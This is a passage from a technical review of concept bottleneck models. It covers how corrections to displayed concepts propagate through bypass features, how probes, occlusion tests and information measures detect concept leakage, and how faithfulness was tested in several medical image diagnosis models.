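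These results come from an unusual design, the Residual Stochastic CBM, in which a correction also changes the bypass. For each photograph, the model predicts an average logit for every concept and every unnamed unit, and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together given the model's uncertainty about that photograph. The model draws sets of logits from this distribution, turns each logit into a 0 or a 1, and passes the results to a linear head.

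When a user corrects the concepts, the model updates the average logits of the unnamed units, $\mu_r$, with the standard formula for a multivariate normal distribution:

$$\mu_r^{\text{new}}=\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(z_c^{\text{new}}-\mu_c\big)$$

Here $\mu_c$ holds the predicted concept logits and $z_c^{\text{new}}$ the corrected ones. $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance between the unnamed units and the concepts. If the user corrects only some of the concepts, the same rule also updates the other concepts.

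Suppose the border has a predicted logit of 2 with a variance of 2, and one unnamed unit has a logit of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the border. A dermatologist marks the border as regular, which sets its logit to −3. The unnamed unit's logit changes by $0.8\div2\times(-5)=-2$, from 1 to −1. At those average logits, its probability of being on drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If the unit held old evidence about the border, the correction has removed some of it.

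That helps the user, but it changes what the test measures. A correction can now reach the decision through the head's weight on the displayed score or through the updated bypass. Even if that weight were zero, the decision could still change. The curves that Marcou and colleagues report include the update, so they measure how well the whole system responds to corrections. To measure dependence on the displayed scores alone, a developer would have to repeat the same edits with the unnamed units frozen. The gap between the two curves would be the effect of the update.

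The flat curve with 500 units is therefore even more striking, because neither route had much effect. A limitation that Marcou and colleagues acknowledge may explain this. Concepts and unnamed units may vary together across photographs even when the covariance predicted for each individual photograph is close to zero. In that case, the formula barely changes the bypass.

### Training a model to respond

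The special training is an extra loss that Espinosa Zarlenga calls $L_{\text{int}}$. It is the loss on the decision when every displayed concept has its true value $c$:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c,z(x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The theory connects this loss with sufficiency, one of the two conditions for benign leakage. The loss needs only one more run of the head for each training case, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%. Marcou and colleagues use a version in which the unnamed units first adjust to the true concepts.

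On CUB-Incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed features hardly responded to corrections without $L_{\text{int}}$. With it, accuracy rose steeply from 73.3% as concepts were corrected. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than an independently trained strict bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected. The strict bottleneck had started at 47.6%. On the full list of 112 concepts, the same hybrid design responded even without $L_{\text{int}}$, though less than the strict model did. A developer whose concept list is incomplete therefore shouldn't rely on a correction curve from a benchmark with a complete one.

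We can learn little about the bypass from a rising curve, as one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows. It used an ordinary network with no loss that trained any unit to predict a concept. During training, $L_{\text{int}}$ overwrote 22 units in the second-to-last layer with the true concept values, while the other units could carry any information. Correcting those 22 units after training improved accuracy. Without correction, they predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the hybrid. So training can make a network respond to corrections even when its own concept scores are mediocre and a wide bypass remains open.

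The same loss accounts for the overlap in the heads' largest weights. The hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five weights with the strict model when trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, and 2.01 without it. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern for shorter and longer lists, until the lists were long enough that a random selection would match as well.

This is good evidence that $L_{\text{int}}$ changes how the head uses the concepts. But the overlap doesn't measure how much of the decision comes from them, because 500 small weights might add up and because a weight's size depends on the scale of its input. A concept score stays between 0 and 1, so a weight of 3 can move the logit by at most 3. An unnamed feature that runs from −40 to 40 can move it by 8 with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying that feature by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 would leave every decision the same but lower the weight's rank.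 A fairer comparison would add up the concepts' contributions to each logit, do the same for the unnamed features, and report how much each total varies across the test cases.

### Harm before the last correction

$L_{\text{int}}$ applies when a user corrects every concept, but a user shown 50 concept scores is more likely to correct three. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish *endpoint harm*, an increase in average loss after the user corrects all the concepts, from *partial harm*, an increase after the user corrects only some. If $R_S$ is the average loss when the concepts in a set $S$ have their true values and the bypass stays fixed, the harm is $\eta(S)=R_S-R_\varnothing$.

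Suppose the loss is 0.50 at first, 0.56 after one correction and 0.45 after the second and last. The endpoint harm is −0.05, so correcting everything helps, but a user who stops after the first correction has made the prediction worse. $L_{\text{int}}$ depends only on the final 0.45. Verghese and colleagues add a second loss, $L_{\text{mono}}$, which penalises every step that makes things worse:

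$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)\big]$$

$\ell_S$ is the loss on one training case with the concepts in $S$ corrected, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. In the example, the penalty is 0.06 for the first step and zero for the second. Training uses a few randomly sampled steps for each batch of cases. The penalty is not used to update the concept predictor, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its displayed scores less accurate.

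They tested the two losses on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained three hybrid CBMs, each with 32 unnamed features and a linear head, then corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders.

| Average over the 80 concept lists | Neither loss | $L_{\text{int}}$ | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
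| Largest partial harm found | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Endpoint harm | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Accuracy before correction | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The 91.2% figure uses a very low threshold for harm. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any of its 49 intermediate states exceeds the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. The figure does not measure the chance that a particular correction does harm.

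The harms are small, however. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 reduces the typical probability by about 0.5% (a factor of $e^{-0.0054}$). With $L_{\text{mono}}$ the reduction is about 0.04%. Even the endpoint harm without either loss is a reduction of only 2%.

These averages over 2,374 photographs could hide large increases in loss on a few of them, though. An average increase of 0.0054 could mean that 99 photographs in 100 are unaffected while the loss on the remaining one rises by 0.54, enough to cut the probability of the right species from 0.60 to 0.35. For a medical model, the developer should also report how many decisions change from right to wrong after one, two or three corrections.

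$L_{\text{int}}$ also increased the error of the displayed scores by about a tenth, and adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ removed roughly two thirds of that increase. The effect is modest, but it matters because users read these scores.

Verghese and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment with five named concepts, few enough to check all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders. With neither loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. $L_{\text{int}}$ removed the endpoint harm but left partial harm, and adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Harm grew when the missing concepts mattered more to the answer. The same trend appeared on CUB, where an increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness went with only 0.13 standard deviations more endpoint harm and 0.19 standard deviations more harmful orders, although Verghese and colleagues call the trend strong.

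### Combinations that never occur

Some of this harm may come from impossible inputs. Suppose a model wrongly scores a bird's black wing as brown. Correcting only "black wing" gives the head an input in which the wing is both colours, a combination that may never have appeared in training. The head's response to that input is weak evidence of how it treats real birds. Verghese and colleagues corrected attributes one at a time, and they list implausible intermediate states as a limitation. They also took the true values from noisy labels on individual photographs, so some of the corrections may have been wrong.

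Correcting a whole group at once, as Koh and colleagues did, removes contradictions of this kind but not contradictions between groups, such as a duck's bill on a bird with a hummingbird's wings. Random values are the most likely to produce contradictions. The 22 concepts of CUB-Incomplete allow about 4.2 million combinations, and the 200 species account for at most 200 of them.

An auditor can avoid impossible combinations of concepts by copying all the concept scores from another test case. Given two lesions with different diagnoses, the auditor replaces the second lesion's displayed scores with the first's and keeps the second's bypass values. A strict bottleneck must then always repeat the first lesion's diagnosis, which provides an exact standard for comparison. In a hybrid CBM, the auditor counts how often the diagnosis matches the first lesion's, the second's or neither. The percentile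 rule isn't needed because the model itself produced the inserted scores.

The borrowed scores can still conflict with the bypass. For example, one lesion's scores may indicate a regular border while the other's unnamed features encode an irregular one. Pairing lesions with easily confused diagnoses makes the conflict milder, but no choice of concept values can rule it out, because holding the bypass fixed creates it. The conflict is a confound for an auditor who wants to know what ordinary decisions depend on, since the head may respond in ways it never would to a normal case. A developer who wants to know whether corrections are safe should include it in the test, because a dermatologist who overrules a wrong border score creates the same conflict.

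## Rebuilding decisions from the displayed scores and hiding the evidence

Switching off a bypass or editing a concept requires access to the model's internals. An outside auditor may have only the displayed scores, the decisions and the right answers for a set of cases, but these are enough to estimate how much of the model's accuracy the scores could account for. An auditor who can also run the model on altered pictures can hide part of a picture to test whether a concept's score depends on that concept being visible.

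### The probe and the bypass gap

A *probe* is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on values from a finished model to find out what information they contain. For a concept model, the steps are:

1. Record the displayed scores for a set of training cases and a separate set of test cases.
2. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the right answer from those scores alone.
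3. Compare its accuracy on the test cases with the model's own accuracy.

The difference is the *bypass gap*:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{model}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}$$

If a model classifies 90% of lesions correctly and a probe using only the displayed scores gets 75%, the 15-point gap shows that the model uses other information only if no classifier could do better than 75% from those scores. The probe's accuracy is a minimum, and another classifier might do better. A probe that is too simple or has too little training data makes the gap look larger than it is.

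A probe never receives the bypass, so it doesn't need a replacement value for it, as the switch-off test does. The drawback is that the auditor studies a new head instead of the one that makes the decisions.

### The audit on CUB

Saralajew and colleagues used probes to find where concept models get their accuracy on the bird photographs. They trained a CEM and an ordinary, jointly trained CBM on the usual 112 concepts, running each model three times with per-species labels and three times with the original per-image labels. They fitted probes to the displayed scores, to the same scores rounded to "present" or "absent", and to the CEM's hidden vectors.

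| Model and labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on hidden vectors | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |
| CEM, per-species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| CBM, per-species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |

With per-image labels, decisions rebuilt from the CEM's displayed scores are much less accurate than the CEM's own, but those rebuilt from its hidden vectors are just as accurate. The information missing from the scores is therefore in the vectors, which the user doesn't see.

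Saralajew and colleagues also take the vector probe's success as evidence that their probing method is strong enough. This is only partly convincing, because the head in the original CEM design is a single linear layer on those vectors, so a linear probe is well suited to them. The same kind of probe might still miss combinations of the displayed scores, and a more flexible probe on the scores would show whether it did.

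The gap is smaller with per-species labels, but the CEM doesn't necessarily rely more on visible evidence. A network that recognises the species can output all 112 scores it learned for that species, and a probe can then recover the species from those scores.

Comparing accuracies can also understate how often the decisions differ. In another check on a CEM trained with per-species labels, Saralajew and colleagues rounded its scores and chose the species whose label list differed from them in the fewest places. This gave the right species for 70.5% of the photographs, about 6 points below the CEM's own accuracy, but it matched the CEM's decision on only 79.5%, so the two disagreed on about one photograph in five. An auditor can get a similar figure from a probe by training it to predict the model's decisions instead of the right answers and counting the matches.

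### A gap in a model without a bypass

The ordinary CBM also has a gap: 1.0 points with per-image labels and 3.6 with per-species labels. Saralajew and colleagues read the 3.6-point gap as a sign of "residual dependence on non-concept pathways", though they add that part of it may come from how the head was trained. But they define a CBM as a strict bottleneck, which has no pathway except through the concepts. If a trace of the head's inputs confirms this, the whole gap is the method's own error.

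The 1.0-point gap is within the variation between runs, since the CBM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The 3.6-point gap is too large to attribute to that variation, but at least two differences between the head and the probe could explain it.

One is that the head was trained together with the rest of the network, so training could adjust the scores to suit the head. The probe was trained on frozen scores, and it had to fit 22,400 weights (112 concepts times 200 species) to 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species.

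The other possible difference is the scale of the scores. If the head takes logits and the probe receives probabilities, the same information can be harder for a linear probe to use. For example, two birds with logits of 4.6 and 6.9 on the same concept have probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999. A head with a weight of 1 on the logit separates the birds by 2.3. A linear probe would need a weight of about 255 on the probability to do the same, and logistic regression software usually penalises weights that large.

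The strict bottleneck is therefore a useful control for the CEM. With per-image labels, the CEM's gap is 15.3 points and the strict bottleneck's is 1.0, so the CEM almost certainly uses information outside its scores. With per-species labels, the gaps are 7.2 and 3.6 points, so up to half of the CEM's gap could be the method's error. The vector probe fell only 1.9 points short of the CEM, which suggests a smaller error. Neither figure is an exact correction, because the error may differ between models.

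### How much the labels can support

Another check uses the labels instead of the model. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true per-image labels, without photographs, to see how well the 112 concepts identify a species. The best classifier, a small neural network, reached 37.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Logistic regression and decision trees did slightly worse. Per-species labels can't be used for this check because they always identify the species.

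Every model in the table is far more accurate than 37.5%, but that doesn't prove that any of them bypasses its concepts. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the centre of a band rather than a ceiling, because the crowdworkers' mistakes lower it and because the labels record only "present" or "absent", whereas a network might legitimately measure how curved a beak is. Falling inside the band doesn't show that a model is sound either, since it could reach 37% by using the background.

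The concept scores give a stronger reason for suspicion. Given how often the per-species and per-image labels disagree, a network that scored only what was visible in the image would match the per-species labels about 82% of the time. The CEM trained on the per-species labels matched them 94.9% of the time, but it matched the per-image labels only 81.2% of the time. Much of its apparent skill at recognising concepts is therefore predicting what is typical of the species. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw a concept that the species vote had marked as absent, which can happen when the males and females of a species look different.

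### How species information enters the scores

Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be benign, but argue that a developer has to know where the extra information comes from before deciding whether it is. They therefore tested how much species information reaches the scores when the model has no bypass.

They mainly varied the *receptive field*, the area of the picture that a feature can depend on. In a standard network such as ResNet50, each feature can depend on most or all of the picture, so a "brown head" score may use the wings or the background. BagNet, another type of network, limits each feature to a small square patch. For each concept, the test model compares the features at each location with a learned pattern and uses the best match as the score. Training used only the concept labels, except in the last row of the table, where the model also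 learned to predict the species. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen scores alone, so its accuracy depends only on what the scores contain.

| Features | Patch as share of picture | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
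| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels, also trained on species | 2.2% | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting the features to patches of 33 pixels lowered species accuracy from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores came from outside any local patch. In the last row, the decision loss raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by 20, which shows that it also adds species information to the scores.

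Against the per-image labels, the concept scores of the 33-pixel BagNet model were right 80.0% of the time, close to the CEM's 81.2%. Against the per-species labels, it did worse, getting about 11 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph instead of 5. More concept mistakes would make any model worse at naming species, which could weaken the first conclusion. But the per-image result suggests that the small patches mainly reduced the model's ability to predict what it couldn't see. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that changing the backbone may change more than the receptive field, so the 29 points are not a precise measure of the receptive field's effect.

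They add that the 33-pixel model carries roughly as much species information as the labels do. This is weaker evidence because the band they accept around 37% is wide enough to include many models. It includes both the 42.8% this model reached with per-species labels and the 25.2% it reached with per-image labels.

Small patches also help an auditor, because each score comes from one patch whose position is known. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named by the concept, in images 224 pixels wide. With per-species labels, it did for 80% of head and bill concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model often scored belly colour from a patch on the head, which is the best guide to the species. With per-image labels, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%. A strict bottleneck with local features can thus base its scores on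 the wrong evidence.

### Hiding the evidence

Most models don't show which part of a picture a score came from. An auditor can test them by hiding the relevant part and measuring how far the score falls. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) demonstrates this with a bird photograph with the bill removed. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, it did so even with the whole head removed.

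Heidemann and colleagues' experiments with computer-generated shapes point to one cause. When a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the network could fit the data without learning both. On new pictures where the two shapes appeared independently, it judged the torus correctly 99.5% of the time and the icosphere only 43.1%. They also describe a check that needs no picture editing, in which the auditor takes any two concepts and compares accuracy on pictures where both or neither are present with accuracy on pictures where only one is. On CUB, the second figure was lower for strongly correlated concepts, as expected if the network uses one concept as a stand-in for the other.

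Saralajew and colleagues ran the hiding test on a large scale. For each concept that was present, they blurred the body part it refers to and recorded how far the concept's score fell and whether the species decision changed. For comparison, they also blurred unrelated parts and random areas. They tested the CEM and the 33-pixel BagNet model, both trained on per-species labels.

| Model | Fall in score: relevant part | Unrelated part | Random area | Decisions changed by blurring the relevant part |
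|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% of 25,994 pairs |
| BagNet model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% of 69,228 pairs |

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two rows. The models have different backbones, score scales and image preparation, and were tested on different image–concept pairs.

In the CEM, blurring the part relevant to a concept such as "wing colour" barely lowered that concept's score, and hardly more than blurring an unrelated part did. Yet the species decision changed in nearly a fifth of the pairs. Saralajew and colleagues cite an earlier masking study with a similar result, in which hiding either the relevant or an irrelevant region changed the concept accuracy of CEMs by at most 3.5 points.

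The BagNet model's scores responded much more to the relevant part than to a random area, but the response came largely from the head. Blurring a head part lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, compared with only 0.135 for concepts elsewhere on the body.

The test doesn't establish that 19.4% of the CEM's decisions depend on the bypass. Blurring a wing can also change the displayed scores of other concepts, and those changes could alter the decision without any bypass. An average fall of 0.034 could occur if one score in thirty dropped from 1 to 0 while the rest stayed the same. Some decisions might have changed wherever the blur fell, so the test needs to count how many change when random areas are blurred.

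A developer with access to the model can separate the routes by running the head on mixed inputs. One run combines the displayed scores from the blurred photograph with the pairs of vectors from the original, and another does the reverse. If the decision changes only when the blurred photograph's vectors are used, the change came through the bypass.

### Measuring leakage directly

Probes show leakage indirectly, through the accuracy that the scores support. Other measures try to quantify the leaked information itself.

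Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the displayed scores $\hat C$ add about the answer $Y$ for someone who already knows the true concept values $C$:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

They estimate the leakage by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts alone and one on the true concepts plus the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.6, the estimated leakage is 0.3.

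Neither classifier will be perfect, so each loss exceeds the lowest possible one by some amount. If those amounts are $K_1$ and $K_2$, the method actually measures

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)+K_1-K_2.$$

The second classifier has more inputs and can overfit more easily, which raises $K_2$ and makes leakage look smaller than it is. Overfitting can also make the estimate negative, although information can't be negative. Makonnen and colleagues got some negative estimates, all in their smallest setting.

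They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they could set the amount of leakage. They built the concept labels from some of the input features and let the remaining features leak into the scores at 30 levels. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. These tests support using the measure to compare similar models, but they don't establish that any single value is accurate on real images.

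Parisini and colleagues use two scores. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) measures how much more a concept's representation reveals about the decision than the true concept does. The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) makes the same comparison for information about other concepts. They found that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when users correct its concepts, better than earlier measures do.

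A measure based on this kind of difference can miss leakage that replaces the concept instead of adding to it. Suppose a lesion's severity depends on whether its border is irregular and whether it is ulcerated, each feature occurs independently in half of all lesions, and severity reveals both. If the "irregular border" score tracks ulceration instead, it gives one bit of information about severity, as the true border would, so the difference is zero. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues gives one bit, because the score reveals ulceration, which the true border does not. Checking concept accuracy would also expose this fault, since the score would match the true border only half the time.

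In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) propose *Irrelevant Concept Contribution*, which measures how far irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision. They use "leakage" for any decision that relevant information doesn't support. They report that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets while using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the decision. This measure is closer to what a user wants to know, but it covers only the named concepts' contributions, so it can't show how much a bypass adds to them.

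### Information that is present but unused

A probe, CTL and ICL all measure what the concept scores contain, but the head may not use that information. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of cartoon robots, in which models infer a robot's type from its body parts. Until a user corrects a concept, an energy-based design called ECBM predicts the type from the image, not from its concepts. Its CTL and ICL scores were still near zero, which indicates no leakage and would normally suggest a trustworthy model.

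The problem appeared when users corrected concepts. ECBM's accuracy was 86.9% without corrections, but it fell to 83.4% when users could correct one concept per robot. Every correction was true, but the first one makes the model switch to its own concept predictions. Accuracy rose only when users could correct all seven concepts, reaching 93.7%.

The bypass gap can mislead in the same way. Imagine a hybrid CBM for birds whose head ignores the displayed scores and uses only unnamed features. If training used per-species labels, the network might recognise the species and produce a matching list of scores. A probe could then predict the species from those scores about as well as the model does, so the gap would be close to zero even though correcting a score would never change a decision. A large gap from a well-trained probe is good evidence that the model uses information outside its displayed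 scores, but a small gap shows only that the scores would have been enough. To find out whether the head uses them, the auditor still has to change the scores or switch off the bypass.

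## Diagnostic models in medicine: what published tests show

Developers of diagnostic models often test whether their explanations are *faithful*, meaning that the displayed concepts reflect how the model reaches a diagnosis. How much these tests can show depends on the diagnostic head's inputs, which most papers give in their equations.

### A direct route for the image

Hu and colleagues added image features to their Stable Vision Concept Transformer (SVCT) because concepts alone cost too much accuracy. In their notation, the head receives the image features $f(X)$ and the concept features $W_cf(X)$:

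$$F(X)=[f(X),\,W_cf(X)]$$

The backbone is a standard-size vision transformer that produces 768 features. For the skin lesions in HAM10000, the head therefore receives these 768 unnamed features alongside 79 concept features.

On four medical datasets, a concept-only model was 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate than an unrestricted classifier, while SVCT was within 0.3 points of the classifier. The largest loss, 5.5 points on HAM10000, depended partly on the concept list, which a language model had written. With two other generated lists, the losses were 3.0 and 3.6 points.

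The data may also have favoured the image features. HAM10000 has far more images of some diagnoses than of others, and Hu and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling the rare ones. They don't say whether they did this before or after setting aside the test images. If they did it before, copies of the same photograph could have ended up in both training and testing, and a head with 768 extra inputs is better able to memorise photographs.

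Other results suggest that a strict bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, built a CBM whose linear head receives only concept scores. On 1,000 chest X-rays with five possible findings, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for a linear classifier on image features. On ovarian ultrasound scans from the Mayo Clinic, its accuracy was 85% on one test set and 74% on another, compared with 89% and 73% for the original model.

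Hu and colleagues' main test of faithfulness measures stability. They add a small disturbance to the image, designed to mislead the network, and compare the concept vector before ($c_1$) and after ($c_2$):

$$\frac{\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert}{\lVert c_1\rVert}$$

To resist such disturbances, SVCT adds random noise to its input and removes it with a denoising model before computing the concepts. Under the strongest disturbance on HAM10000, its concept vector changed by 17% of its length, compared with 46% for the same design without this step. This stability is useful because a doctor can't rely on an explanation that changes with invisible noise. But the measure doesn't include the diagnosis, so a model whose head ignored the concepts could get the same score.

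They also show a few cases in which correcting a concept corrected the diagnosis, or a wrong edit made it incorrect. These cases prove that the head sometimes uses the concepts, but they are too few to show how often. Another experiment removed the image features and trained a new head, which lowered accuracy on HAM10000 from 99.05% to 94.32%. This measures how well a different model performs with concepts alone. Measuring how much the original model relies on $f(X)$ would require a switch-off test on $f(X)$, with the concept features left unchanged.

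Hu and colleagues could fairly answer that they never promised a strict bottleneck, since they describe the concepts as "supplementary information". They could also point out that SVCT missed fewer positive cases on HAM10000, detecting 99.0% of them against 88.8% for the concept-only model. On lung scans for COVID-19, however, SVCT detected only slightly more positive cases than the concept-only model (81.9% against 79.8%) and correctly identified fewer negative ones (80.4% against 86.1%).

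### An early diagnosis among the named features

Combining named and unnamed evidence is an older idea. *MS‐Net* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is malignant. A network reduces the scan to 1,024 unnamed features, and ten separate branches each compute one output from them. Eight outputs are properties that radiologists use, such as spiculation (spikes at the nodule's edge). The other two are complete diagnoses, one modelled on an individual radiologist and one on a panel. A small final network uses all ten outputs to refine the two diagnoses.

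The early diagnoses are a bypass because they reach the final network without passing through the eight named properties. Their labels are readable, but "panel diagnosis: malignant" doesn't explain the diagnosis. The early diagnoses are also nearly as accurate as the refined ones. Refinement raised accuracy from 91.4% to 92.2% for the panel diagnosis and from 87.2% to 88.3% for the individual diagnosis, and part of that gain may have come from combining the two early diagnoses.

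This doesn't prove that the final network ignores the named properties, since they may contain much of the same information as the early diagnoses. A probe trained only on the eight properties would show how well they support a diagnosis. Changing the properties while holding the early diagnoses fixed would show whether the final network uses them. Dai and colleagues report neither test, but they are open about the design. They call the early diagnoses "entirely data-driven" and present the named properties as a by-product that makes the result easier to interpret.

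### Diagnosing from a list of words

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) describes a system whose head never receives the image. In the first step, a vision-language model, which learns to match pictures with text, compares a photograph of a skin lesion with the name of each concept. It keeps the concepts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. In the second step, a language model reads the names of those concepts in a prompt and gives a diagnosis.

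The basic version has no bypass, and it leaves little room for leakage because each concept is either in the list or not. In Debot and Marra's terms, it has representation interpretability but not functional interpretability, because nobody can follow how a language model with billions of weights turns the list into a diagnosis.

Patrício and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the model identifies correctly. On three collections of skin images, their best combinations beat a conventional CBM by 8% (PH²), 1.5% (Derm7pt) and 5% (HAM10000). The main comparisons were with other concept models, so these gains don't show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy relative to a fully trained unrestricted classifier.

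A more elaborate version may reopen a path around the concepts. It finds the training images whose features most resemble the new image, then adds those patients' concepts and correct diagnoses to the prompt as solved examples. Two lesions with identical concept lists can therefore get different examples and different diagnoses. If all eight examples are melanomas, the language model might answer "melanoma" whatever the new lesion's concepts are. Adding just one example clearly improved the results on PH², to 83.6% with one language model and 85.1% with another.

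A developer could measure this effect by keeping each patient's concept list and swapping in the examples chosen for another patient. Choosing examples with similar concept lists, rather than similar images, would close the path.

Patrício and colleagues also replaced all the predicted concepts with expert annotations, which raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets. In the basic version, the design already guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the listed concepts, so the result mainly shows that better concepts improve the diagnosis. Some of the gain may come from the change in vocabulary, because the predicted concepts came from a list associated with the vision-language model, while the annotations used each dataset's own terms.

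### Two wrong concepts out of seven

Dong, Lin and Yang (2025), in *CoPA*, use a design that looks like a CEM but may be a strict bottleneck. Each concept has several possible values. For "pigment network", a pattern of brown lines in a lesion, they are "typical" and "atypical". A text encoder turns each value into a vector, and the model mixes these vectors according to its scores. If "atypical" scores 0.8, the mixture is

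$$D_i=0.8\,t_{\text{atypical}}+0.2\,t_{\text{typical}}.$$

Unlike a CEM's vectors, these come from words and are the same for every patient, which leaves the scores as the only part of $D_i$ that varies. The head then computes

$$\hat y=\text{FC}\Big(\sum_i\alpha_iD_i\Big),$$

where FC is a single layer of weights and $\alpha_i$ is the importance of concept $i$.

A gating network sets the values of $\alpha_i$, but Dong and colleagues don't specify its input. If it receives only the mixtures, CoPA has no bypass. If it receives image features, the image can change the weights directly, as in CBM-AUC. They have published their code, so an auditor could check which input the network receives.

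Dong and colleagues tested faithfulness by editing one or two of the seven concepts in Derm7pt. Accuracy was 86.0% without edits. Making one correct concept wrong lowered it by 2.4 points, and making two wrong lowered it by 3.2. Correcting one mistake raised it by 0.5 points, and correcting two raised it by 1.1. They conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The test set contains about 124 lesions, so a fall of 2.4 points is about three diagnoses and a fall of 3.2 points is about four, averaged over three training runs. With two concepts wrong, the model was still 13 points more accurate than calling every lesion a harmless mole, which would give about 70% accuracy.

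The small falls do not show that there is a bypass either. Several of the seven concepts are signs of the same disease, so a strict bottleneck could tolerate two mistakes.

CoPA gets 77.1% of concept values right, which leaves an average of 1.6 mistakes per lesion. Correcting up to two concepts should therefore remove most of these mistakes, but it raises diagnostic accuracy only to 87.1%. Most of the wrong diagnoses probably have another cause, such as missing concepts or a head that combines the concepts poorly.

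Dong and colleagues could fairly answer that no test is needed if the gate depends only on the concepts, because the design then guarantees reliance on them. Replacing all seven scores with those from another lesion would check this directly. If the gate does depend only on the concepts, CoPA is also further evidence that a bypass is unnecessary. On Derm7pt, CoPA was 6 points more accurate than the hybrid PCBM-h, though the two models also differ in how they extract concepts.

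### Removing the most confident concepts

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a larger effect. Its model, HyperCBM, can learn when only some of the training images have concept labels. One task is to grade placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. The dataset has 671 ultrasound scans, 45 concepts and three severity levels.

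HyperCBM is based on a CEM. It adds layers that let the vectors of related concepts exchange information, and the head receives the result.

Yang and colleagues set every concept score above a threshold to zero and recorded the effect on the diagnosis:

| Scores set to zero | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.867 |
| Above 0.8 | 71.3% | 0.841 |
| Above 0.1 | 56.4% | 0.702 |

They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on the predicted concepts. Their evidence is better than CoPA's. Performance fell almost steadily as they removed more concepts, and the 16.5-point fall corresponds to about 22 of the roughly 134 test scans, so the edits clearly affect the head.

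The reason is less clear. A scan with almost no findings among 45 concepts may never occur in training, and the head might handle such an input badly whichever concepts were missing. Comparing the result with random edits would help. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this comparison for everyday objects and birds. It removes the concepts that contribute most to a decision and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also support the decision. For HyperCBM, the comparison would be most useful at the higher thresholds, because at 0.1 there may be few concepts left to choose from.

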